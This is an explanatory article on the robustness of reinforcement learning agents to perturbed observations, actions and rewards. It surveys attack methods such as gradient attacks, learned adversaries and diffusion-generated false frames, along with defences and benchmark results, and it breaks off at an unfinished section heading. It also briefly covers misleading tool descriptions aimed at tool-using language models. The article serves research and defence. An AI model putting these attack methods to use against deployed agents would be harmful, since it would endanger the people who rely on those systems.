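# Robustness of reinforcement learning to perturbed observations, actions and rewards

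## The reinforcement learning loop and the points where it can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. Researchers call the program the agent and everything around it the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robots, energy systems and the training of language models.

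Any of these three signals can be wrong. A camera gets dirty, a motor turns further than commanded, a scoring program contains a bug, or somebody tampers with one of them. A perturbation is any such change to a signal between agent and environment, whatever its cause. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as the agent's ability to maintain its performance in deployment despite slight changes in conditions or minor perturbations. That definition covers only deployment. Signals can also be perturbed while the agent is learning, and the damage to the agent then persists after the signals are clean again.

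### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, S, which describe the situation the environment can be in;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function, R(s, a);
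- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent often cannot observe the state directly. For example, a robot's camera captures an image of a room, but not the exact position of everything in it. A partially observable MDP covers this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state.

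A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. The value of a policy from state s is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows π. Both values satisfy recursive identities called Bellman equations. The value of a state, for example, equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, a standard MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, so the agent never needs to choose actions at random to act optimally.

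A very small example is enough to show most of what perturbations do. A cart reaches a junction that is clear or blocked with equal chance. If the cart goes, it earns +1 when the junction is clear and −4 when it is blocked. If it waits, it earns 0. The episode then ends. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes such single-step problems as bandits, a special type of MDP. Discounting plays no part in them, and the value of a policy is simply its average reward. The cart has four deterministic policies:

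| Policy | Reward if clear | Reward if blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go when clear, wait when blocked | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go | +1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Wait when clear, go when blocked | 0 | −4 | −2 |

The best policy earns an average reward of 0.5. Waiting when the right action is to go lowers the reward by 1, and going when the right action is to wait lowers it by 4.

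### Learning a policy and running it

During training, a learning algorithm uses the reward to change the policy. After training, developers commonly freeze the policy's weights. The policy still turns observations into actions, but rewards no longer change it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide learning algorithms into value-based methods, which estimate how good each action is, and policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly. Some algorithms combine the two. Three of them recur throughout the research on robustness:

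- DQN, or deep Q-network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), trains a network to estimate the value of every available action and then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy on it, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes.
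- SAC, or soft actor-critic, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trains a policy alongside an estimate of action values, and maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

DQN makes it easy to see how a bad signal gets into a policy. The algorithm stores each experience as a record of the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. It then draws stored records at random, and for each one it moves its estimate of the action's value towards a target:

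r + γ · max Q(next observation, a′), taken over the possible next actions a′

A wrong reward enters the target directly. The error then spreads through the second term to the estimates for situations that lead to the one with the wrong reward. Because the algorithm may use one record in many updates, a single corrupted record can distort the estimates repeatedly.

The true reward is the one the designer intends, and the reported reward is the one the learner receives. They can differ without any fault or attack. Scores vary greatly in scale from one Atari game to another, so Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, and evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. They acknowledged that this could affect performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. At the junction,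 the same clipping would turn −4 into −1. A cart that sees the junction would still learn the right policy, because going remains better than waiting when the way is clear and worse when it is blocked. A cart with no sensor could not learn from the clipped rewards that waiting is better, because the rewards for always going would average 0, the same as for waiting, when their true average is −1.5.

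### One time step, in order

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits a single time step into four "subtimes". At each one, information passes between the agent and the environment, and an attacker can change that information. The paper calls these points attack surfaces.

1. *The environment enters a state.* A state attack replaces this state with another. The observation, the reward and the next state all follow from the replacement. At the junction, somebody rolls a barrier across a clear track. The sensor correctly reports a blocked junction, the cart waits, and it misses a reward of 1.
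2. *The agent receives an observation.* An observation attack substitutes a false one and leaves the world as it was. Its only influence runs through the agent's choice of action. The sensor reports "clear" at a blocked junction, the cart goes, and the result is −4.
3. *The environment receives the action.* An action attack substitutes a different action, and both the reward and the next state follow from the substitute. The cart's policy correctly selects "wait", the motor drives forward anyway, and the result is again −4.
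4. *The agent receives the reward.* A reward attack substitutes a false number. The cart has already driven into the blocked junction and the true reward is −4, but the learner receives +1.

The last attack, on the reward, differs from the other three because it can change the victim's behaviour only if a learning algorithm uses the false reward. McMahan and colleagues study a victim with a fixed policy and show that finding the best attack on it amounts to solving an MDP. A reward attack on such a victim changes the reward it receives but not how it acts.

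The same sequence applies to accidents, although an attacker is a convenient way to describe it. A loose cable between the controller and the motor is a disturbance at the third point, whether or not someone loosened it.

### The Disrupted-MDP

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built the same interruptions into a benchmark, a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks on which researchers can test learning algorithms under disturbance. They call the underlying model a Disrupted-MDP. It adds three functions to the ordinary loop:

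- D_s takes the true state s and returns the state that the agent observes, s̃ = D_s(s);
- D_r takes the reward r and returns the reward that the agent observes, r̃ = D_r(r);
- D_a takes the action a that the agent selects and returns the action that the environment executes, ã = D_a(a).

At the start of each step, the environment outputs a state and a reward, which D_s and D_r alter before they reach the agent. The policy selects an action based on the altered state s̃, D_a changes that action to ã, and the environment moves to its next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, ã). The environment then issues the reward r(s, ã), which passes through D_r at the start of the next step. When all three functions return their inputs unchanged, the process reduces to an ordinary MDP.

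The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ r(s, ã) ], summed over the steps of an episode

This sum uses the real state, the executed action, and the reward before D_r alters it. If the junction is blocked, the policy selects "wait", and D_a turns this into "go", the score is −4 even though the policy made the right choice. If the policy instead selects "go" at a blocked junction and D_r turns the reward from −4 into +1, the score is still −4. The rewards a learner records can therefore be high while its score is low.

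Gu and colleagues also include an environment-disruptor, which can replace the intended transition and reward functions with altered versions. The objective uses the altered versions, so the r in the sum is the true reward, meaning the one the designer wanted, only if the environment-disruptor does not change the reward function.

They also group D_s and D_r together as a single "observation-disruptor", because the agent receives both outputs. This grouping obscures the fact that D_s can change what a frozen policy does at the next step, while D_r can only change a policy that is still learning.

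### Perturbed signals and changed dynamics

Some disturbances change the environment's dynamics but leave the observations, actions and rewards intact. With a heavier load or a stronger wind, the sensor reads correctly and the motor executes its command, but the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a dynamics shift this way in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust learning algorithms. The classical robust MDP covers only this kind of change. It replaces the single transition function P with a set of possible ones, and its solution is the policy with the highest return under the worst member of the set.

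*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano. It separates signal perturbations, which alter observations, actions or rewards, from environment perturbations, which alter gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, or each hand's starting position.

Not everybody draws it in the same place. Schott and colleagues count a perturbed action as a change in dynamics, and mathematically they have a point. If D_a picks the executed action at random, the agent faces a new transition function:

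P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ D_a(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã), summed over the possible executed actions ã

The agent observes only the combined result, so it cannot distinguish a motor that fails to carry out the command to wait from an icy track on which a braked cart slides into the junction. An engineer can tell them apart by comparing the command sent with the command executed, and would repair them differently, which is a good reason to keep the action stage separate. Schott and colleagues also point out that a false observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's decision, while a change in dynamics, even at one step, affects everything after it.

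Delay fits neither group well, because a late observation may accurately describe an earlier moment. Chen and colleagues put latency in its own category.

The same label can also refer to different perturbations. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, test language models that call software tools, and sort their perturbations into observation, action, reward and transition. Their "reward" perturbations are misleading tool descriptions, such as false claims about a tool's cost or response time. The model reads these descriptions before it chooses a tool, and the scoring of its answer stays the same. In the terms of McMahan and colleagues, this is an observation attack on a frozen policy. The benchmark's "reward perturbation" results therefore don't show what happens when a model learns from false rewards.

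### Stage, timing and mode

Describing a policy as "robust to noise" leaves at least three things open: which stage of the loop the noise affects, when it occurs, and how it arises. A result for one combination of these may not hold for another.

The stage is the observation, the action or the reward.

Disturbances can occur during training or at test time. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training-time attacks, also known as data poisoning, as attempts to make the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. Test-time attacks aim to degrade performance during deployment. Benchmarks divide the timing in different ways. Gu and colleagues mainly use an "in-training" setting, where the disturbance is present in both training and testing, and a "post-training" setting, where it is present only in testing. A third combination,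 where the disturbance is present only in training, occurs when a developer trains on corrupted data and then deploys the policy in a clean environment.

Chen and colleagues specify each perturbation by its source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, schedule and random seed, which is more detail than most studies give. They include no field for whether the policy is still learning and don't need one, because they freeze every policy before testing it.

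Stage and timing are independent except at the reward stage. Perturbing the reward at test time has no effect on a frozen policy unless the policy takes reward as an input. Schott and colleagues leave changes to the reward function out of their survey because "the reward function is only used during training". This is reasonable for a survey of trained policies, but it means that such a survey does not cover one of the three stages.

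The mode is random or adversarial. Random perturbations follow a fixed distribution, often Gaussian or uniform, regardless of how much harm they do. In the adversarial mode, an adversary selects the perturbations that do the most harm. The adversary may be a person, an optimisation algorithm or a second policy trained to choose perturbations. *Robust Gymnasium* includes the option of a language model that receives the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state. What counts as harm depends on the attacker's goal, and McMahan and colleagues give two common ones: to minimise the victim's reward, or to make the victim's actions match a target policy as often as possible.

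In the junction example, the mode of disturbance affects how much reward the cart loses. If the cart follows the best policy but one sensor reading in ten is wrong at random, it sometimes waits at clear junctions and sometimes goes at blocked ones, and its average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. An adversary with the same quota of errors would use all of them at blocked junctions, where each error lowers the reward by 4. The average would then fall to 0.1, a loss 60 per cent larger than the one from random errors.

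### What an adversary may change and what it knows

No policy would withstand an adversary with no limits, so researchers fix a perturbation set, the changes the adversary may make. McMahan and colleagues write B(o) for the set of false observations that an attacker may substitute for a true observation o, and define similar sets for states, actions and rewards. Each set depends on the true signal because an attacker trying to avoid detection might, for example, use only images that look like the real one. In their most general version, the set also depends on what has already happened within the time step.

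For observations, the usual choice is all changes below a fixed size:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the true observation, x′ the altered one, and ε the limit. The meaning of ε depends on how one measures the change. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L₀ measure, the adversary may alter only a limited number of pixels, but may alter them greatly. Two studies with the same ε can therefore cover quite different threats. Studies that alter the dynamics are even harder to compare. Schott and colleagues explain that most simulators cannot replay a transition to show where the agent would otherwise have ended up, so researchers often limit the size of the adversary's intervention rather than the size of its effect.

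The size of the set also affects any policy trained to withstand it. According to Schott and colleagues, training with an extremely large set converges to a trivial policy that gives every action equal probability. At the junction, an adversary that may replace any reading with any other makes the sensor useless, so the cart's best policy is instead to wait every time, for an average of 0. Choosing at random would average −0.75. Waiting is safe, but like choosing at random, it ignores the observations and doesn't do the job.

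An adversary's knowledge of the policy is separate from the changes it is allowed to make. A white-box attacker has the policy's architecture and weights, so it can use the network's gradients to calculate which small change to the input would move the output the most. A black-box attacker can observe only the policy's behaviour. One approach, which *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is to train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning, so that it learns from experience which perturbations work.

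Another approach is to build a substitute for the victim's policy, attack the substitute with white-box methods, and try the same perturbations on the original. Training a substitute from scratch requires the original training environment, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that imitating the victim requires either recorded observation-action pairs or the ability to query the policy. The perturbations may also fail to transfer. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the substitute's gradients do not match how the real policy makes decisions and that the perturbations tend to overfit the substitute.

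A policy that withstands a black-box attack may therefore have faced a weak attacker. White-box access is rarer in practice, but Schott and colleagues consider it valuable for testing because developers have the weights of their own policies and can use them to search for the worst case.

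## Perturbing what the agent observes

Random errors are the simplest perturbation of what an agent observes. Suppose the sensor at the junction is wrong with probability p and the cart acts on every reading as if it were right. The cart earns 1 at a clear junction unless the sensor errs, and loses 4 at a blocked one if it does. The average reward, which was 0.25 with one reading in ten wrong, is in general

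½ · (1 − p) · 1 + ½ · p · (−4) = 0.5 − 2.5p

The average falls to 0 at p = 0.2. If p is higher and the cart knows it, the cart does better to wait every time, which earns 0. After a reading of "clear", the junction is clear with probability 1 − p, so going earns (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p on average, which is negative when p exceeds 0.2. The sensor becomes useful again only above p = 0.8, where it is wrong so often that the cart can do the opposite of what it reports and earn 2.5p − 2 on average.

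Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) explain in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that any fixed rule for perturbing observations turns the agent's task into a partially observable MDP. The agent should then act on a belief, a probability for each possible true state, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The 1 − p above is such a belief. Calculating it requires the error rate, which an agent seldom knows. A cart that learned with a working sensor and then faces an error rate of p = 0.4 will still trust its readings and average −0.5.

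### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, the standard model of an adversary that chooses what the agent observes. It adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s) for every state s, containing the false states that the adversary may show the agent. At each step the adversary picks a false state ν(s) from B(s), the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment computes the reward and the next state from that action and the true state s. For example, a GPS error of a few metres changes a car's plan but not its position.

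For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ], summed over a and s′

The policy receives ŝ, while the transition and the reward depend on s. Zhang and colleagues prove that solving this equation is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary is the agent. The adversary's actions are the false states in B(s), and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The victim's policy is fixed, so it counts as part of the adversary's environment. A worst adversary therefore exists and can be deterministic, and an attacker can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Like any agent in an MDP, the adversary can also accept a smaller effect now to do more harm later.

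### Why there may be no best policy

Finding a good policy against such an adversary is harder than finding the adversary. If the adversary at the junction controls the only sensor and can show either reading in either state, the agent cannot tell whether the junction is clear or blocked. Always going earns 1 from a clear junction and −4 from a blocked one, while always waiting earns 0 from both. No policy can earn 1 from the clear junction and 0 from the blocked one. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state, but this problem has none. Always waiting is best only on average over the two states.

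Zhang and colleagues prove the general result using an example with three states arranged in a ring. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and the discount factor is 0.99. Without an adversary, the best policy earns a reward at every step, so its value is 100 from every state. An adversary that can show the agent any state as any other reduces that policy's value to 0. It shows state 1 as state 2, which makes the agent stay, and shows states 2 and 3 as state 1, which makes the agent move, so the agent never earns a reward.

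An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin earns 50 from every state, whatever the adversary does. An agent that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. To earn more from state 1, it would have to move sometimes when it sees state 1, and the adversary could then show it state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3, making it sometimes move there too. So no policy is best from all three states.

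These proofs cover only memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. They also depend on what B(s) contains. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower model in which B(s) contains only false states that have the same best action as the true state. Under that restriction, an optimal robust policy does exist, and it is also optimal when there is no attack. The restriction is reasonable for faint noise on a camera image, but it fails at the junction, where "clear" and "blocked" require different actions.

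### Gradient attacks

The first attacks on reinforcement learning policies came from research on image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, alters an observation x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(π, x) )

L is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from the action it would have chosen on the clean image. The gradient of L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by ε, the most that the L∞ limit allows. DQN outputs action values rather than probabilities, so an attacker first converts them with a softmax, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the image back into the permitted set whenever it leaves.

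Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested FGSM on four Atari games and three learning algorithms in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). In many cases, changing each pixel by ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. That change is less than one step of brightness in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would erase it. The result is therefore better evidence of the networks' sensitivity than of what an attacker could do to a camera feed. Zhang and colleagues used ε = 1/255, a full step of brightness, which an 8-bit image can store. With ten steps of PGD, they lowered a DQN agent's Pong score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

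In this form, FGSM and PGD look for any change of action, whether harmless or disastrous. An attacker can do somewhat better with a critic, a network that estimates values and that many algorithms train alongside the policy. The attacker searches for the false observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest estimated value.

Zhang and colleagues found several faults in this approach. If the critic is inaccurate, its gradient points the wrong way and a weak policy looks robust. PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so some researchers searched for the false state with the lowest value, but the agent may still respond to that state with a good action. Zhang and colleagues proposed two replacements. Their robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic for the finished policy and penalises it if its value estimates change sharply with small changes in the action.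 Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses no critic and changes the agent's action as much as possible.

Even an accurate critic cannot guide an adversary in planning a series of perturbations, because it estimates what will happen if the agent acts normally from the next step on. Such a series might nudge a walking robot slightly to the left at each of twenty steps, without reducing its reward, until the robot reaches a ledge.

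### Learned adversaries

The remedy is to train an adversary directly on the adversary's MDP. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm then trims to fit B(s). Training requires running the victim many times but no access to its weights, so the method also works as a black-box attack.

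The same paper shows that a policy can have this weakness even without a neural network. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly and stored it in a table. The adversary could report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring squares, which was enough to drive the agent into a trap repeatedly and keep it from its goal. This policy needs to keep further away from traps, and a smoother network cannot repair it because it doesn't use one.

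A learned adversary for images has to choose a value for thousands of pixels. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reduces the search with a method called PA-AD, which splits the adversary in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the victim's choice of action. An "actor" then uses the victim's gradients, rather than reinforcement learning, to calculate the change to the observation that pushes the policy that way. The director searches over the victim's actions, of which an Atari game has at most eighteen. Because PA-AD uses gradients, it needs more access to the victim than the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which later papers call SA-RL.

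Li and colleagues ran all of these attacks on agents they had trained with ordinary PPO. The tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used ε = 0.075 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and ε = 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged one.

| Attack | What it searches for | Return, Hopper | Return, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3081 | 5381 |
| Random noise | nothing | 2923 | 5329 |
| Critic | an action with a low estimated value | 2035 | 4696 |
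| MAD | the largest change of action | 1763 | 1768 |
| Robust Sarsa | a low-value action, using a purpose-built critic | 756 | 1097 |
| SA-RL | the lowest total reward | 79 | −1398 |
| PA-AD | the lowest total reward, through a director and an actor | 823 | −3107 |

Testing the Ant policy only with random noise and the critic attack would show a loss of 13 per cent, but the same policy earns a negative return against a learned adversary with the same ε. The negative returns fit what Zhang and colleagues saw on Ant, where robust Sarsa made the robot stop and the learned adversary made it walk the wrong way. Neither learned attack is always the stronger one. PA-AD does the most damage to Ant, but on Hopper it does less than robust Sarsa. An adversary's training may not find the worst case, so even the lowest return in the table is only an upper limit on the true worst-case return.

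### Training against perturbed observations

The obvious defence is to train on attacked observations. Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) retrained a Pong agent on random noise and on FGSM perturbations. Other early work put attacked frames into DQN's replay buffer. Zhang and colleagues tested such methods against stronger attacks, with poor results. A DQN agent trained with half its frames under attack still scored −21 at Pong under PGD, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10. On Hopper, PPO trained with half its steps under attack learned almost nothing. It scored 174 on clean observations, compared with 3168 for ordinary PPO.

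Their own defence leaves the training observations clean and adds a penalty to the objective. For each state, the algorithm estimates how far the policy's action probabilities can move when the observation moves anywhere within B(s), and training reduces that movement. A theorem motivates the penalty. The reward that any adversary can take away is at most α times the largest such movement, where

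α = 2 · [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · (largest reward in one step)

The guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Total discounted reward always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so even without the theorem, we know that no adversary could reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem is therefore useful only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1 per cent.

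The penalty works better in practice than this bound suggests. On Hopper, PPO with the penalty scored 3704 without an attack and 1224 under the worst of five attacks, compared with 734 for ordinary PPO under attack. For DQN, the method tries to keep the top-ranked action the same, and can sometimes certify an action, meaning prove that no perturbation within ε changes it. It certified every action in Pong, so no attack of that size could lower the agent's score of 21, but it certified fewer than half in RoadRunner, a busier game. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody can certify the total reward for most tasks, because the environment is too complex to trace the effects of every possible change of action.

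Without a certificate, the evidence that a defence works is limited to the attacks researchers have tried on it. When Li and colleagues tested the penalty method on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, its return was 2775 under robust Sarsa, one of the attacks in the original evaluation, but only 997 under PA-AD, a later attack.

Zhang and colleagues returned to training under attack, but with a much stronger adversary, in alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The algorithm alternates between training the adversary against a frozen agent and training the agent against a frozen adversary. While the adversary is frozen, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, where past observations help it work out the true state. The researchers therefore gave the agent an LSTM, a network with memory, and found it more robust than a memoryless one. ATLA's drawbacks are the extra computation needed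 to train two networks and its dependence on the adversaries used in training. Belaire and colleagues note that agents trained against known adversaries often remain vulnerable to new ones.

### Ordinary return against robustness

Robust training often lowers the return that an agent earns when nobody attacks it. Li and colleagues trained PPO agents in the ordinary way and against the strongest adversary they could find. On four MuJoCo tasks, the robust agents' return on clean observations was lower by 32, 56, 68 and 72 per cent. A robustness score can therefore be misleading on its own. The robust Ant agent's worst return under six attacks was less than 4 per cent below its clean return, but its clean return was 1709, under a third of what the ordinary agent earned.

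Whether this loss is unavoidable depends on the perturbation set. It is unavoidable at the junction, where a cart that always waits is safe from any sensor error but gives up 0.5 whenever the sensor works. Li and colleagues argue that when false observations never change the best action, one policy can be optimal with and without attacks, and the loss comes from training. A strong adversary lowers the value of every fragile policy. Learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and the path from a poor robust policy to a good one may run through these fragile policies. Training then stops at the poor policy. In a two-state example, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

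Their remedy, BARPO, combines some ordinary training with training against a weaker adversary, which changes the action probabilities as much as it can but doesn't plan to cause long-run harm. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the BARPO agent earned 4837 on clean observations and 3181 under the worst attack. The ordinary agent earned 5048 and −213, and the agent trained against the strongest adversary earned 1412 and 1079. BARPO recovered nearly all of the clean return lost by training against the strongest adversary, which supports the view that the training method caused most of that loss on this task.

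*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also weakens the adversary, but by a different amount in each situation. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open ground the adversary can corrupt almost the whole observation and the agent will recover. The same corruption on the bridge makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing at it. The method therefore requires every attack to leave a share α of the reward within reach:

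best value under this attack ≥ worst-case value + α · (value without attack − worst-case value)

The "best value" is the value of a policy that has adapted to the attack. The definition applies to every state and action, but the cart's average reward is enough to illustrate it. The cart can earn 0.5 without errors and 0 against an unrestricted adversary. With α = 0.6, it must still be able to earn at least 0.3 under attack. If the attack flips readings at random, 0.5 − 2.5p must be at least 0.3, so the adversary may flip at most 8 per cent of the readings.

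In larger problems nobody can calculate these values, so the algorithm trains a critic to predict the return for each possible perturbation size. It uses the predictions to find the largest size that meets the condition, and draws most training perturbations from below it. The researchers fine-tuned a SAC agent on HalfCheetah with this method. Agents trained on one constant perturbation size were robust mainly to that size. Agents trained on random sizes did better across the range, and the reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. The evidence comes from one task and three training runs per setting, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

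*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) questions the focus on the worst case, because real attackers have to get past protected sensors and many lack the computing power to find the best attack. Its method trains a small set of policies instead of one cautious policy, and after deployment shifts weight towards those that earn more reward. A cart could hold "follow the sensor" and "always wait" in such a set, but it would move towards waiting only after it had suffered collisions. Belaire and colleagues put the adaptation period at 800 complete runs and consider that unacceptable for a self-driving car. The method is also vulnerable to false rewards after deployment, which could shift its weights but would not affect a frozen policy.

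### Perturbations that change what an image means

Most of the attacks above add noise of limited size to an image. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that recent defences look strong because such noise rarely changes what the image shows. In their driving simulator, PGD with a limit of 15/255 covered the picture in visible noise but did not move the pedestrians on the crossing, so a defence that removes noise can recover the scene.

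Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They train the model on ordinary play to produce a plausible next frame from the preceding ones. During the attack, two further signals steer each step of the generation. One moves the frame towards images that make the victim choose an action of low value in the true state. The other comes from a network trained to recognise normal frames, and keeps the image realistic. The attack has two versions:

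- SHIFT-O continues from the true history. In the driving example, it shows the crossing with the pedestrians removed.
- SHIFT-I continues from the false history that the agent has already seen. It can show a consistent drive in which the car has passed the crossing, while the real car is still approaching it.

In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, an ordinary DQN agent scores 34.1 without an attack. Sun and colleagues attacked DP-DQN, a defence that itself uses a diffusion model to clean up images. It scored 29.0 under either PGD or PA-AD, each with a limit of 15/255, 21.8 under SHIFT-O, and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. In the driving simulator, SHIFT-I reduced the return from 40.3 to 6.2 or less with each of five defences.

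According to the paper's summary, reward falls by more than 50 per cent in various environments, but the detailed results vary more. When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the frames in Freeway, an agent with another diffusion-based defence, DMBP, still scored 31.0, a loss of 9 per cent. The attacker also has the advantage of knowing the policy and the defence and seeing the true state in real time.

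Even so, the attack exploits a weakness that the usual penalties and certificates cannot address. A certificate for ε = 1/255 covers images that differ from the true one by at most one step of brightness, and a picture without the pedestrians lies far outside that set. A larger ε would not help either, because driving on is the right response to an empty crossing, and a policy that kept the same action for both pictures would be useless. The false reading at the junction poses the same problem, since a false "clear" is identical to a true one. Protection has to come from information outside the single image, such as a second sensor or a memory of where the pedestrians were a moment ago. Memory can help detect SHIFT-O because objects vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I is harder to catch from memory, but one glimpse of the true state would expose it.

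### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Many defences process the observation before it reaches the policy and leave the policy itself unchanged. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared seven of these defences on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a motorway (Highway). They trained a DQN, a PPO and a SAC agent on each task, six in total. They tested each agent with no attack and under three attacks, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, the last of which alters only the most influential parts of the observation. With seven defences and an undefended condition, this gives 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each ran for 600 episodes, spread over five values of ε from 0 to 0.05.

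The score is the agent's return across all values of ε, divided by its return with no attack and no defence, so 1 means no loss. These are some of the results:

| Agent and attack | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Feature squeezing | Adversarial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
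| Highway, SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.153 |

Temporal smoothing replaces each observation with the average of the last three. Feature squeezing rounds every number to one of sixteen levels. The detector replaces observations it flags as unusual with the last one it classified as normal. On LunarLander, FGSM reduced the DQN agent's return by about a fifth, and using the detector as a defence made the return negative. A landing spacecraft changes position and speed quickly, so replacing a new observation with an old one may mislead the agent more than the attack does.

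Mohan and colleagues call temporal smoothing consistently strong, but their figures support this only for LunarLander. On Highway, the attacks did not reduce the SAC agent's return, but smoothing cut it almost in half.

Two of the six agents also show why a high score may not mean robustness. PPO on LunarLander scored above 1 under all three attacks without any defence, which would mean that the attacks improved it. The researchers attributed this to a policy so weak that random disturbance sometimes helped. PPO on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every reported defence, including those that badly distorted the SAC agent's observations. The most likely explanation is that the policy takes much the same actions whatever it observes.

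The benchmark probably makes the defences look better than they are, too. Its attacks calculate their gradients from the policy alone, without accounting for the defence that will process the altered observation. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the average of three observations. The benchmark also has no learned adversaries, which did by far the most damage to Ant.

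## Perturbing the actions the agent takes

Unlike a false observation, a perturbed action can do harm even when the policy chooses correctly. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference between the chosen and executed actions to malfunctions and inaccurate execution.

Delay is a common cause of perturbed actions. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* that simple simulations often ignore the delay between a command and its execution. With a delay of one step, the environment executes the action that the agent chose for the previous state, so a command to brake may take effect when the cart is already in the junction. Interference is another cause. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) note in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*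 that an attack on a motor may go undetected if it acts faster than the sensors take readings.

### An unreliable motor at the junction

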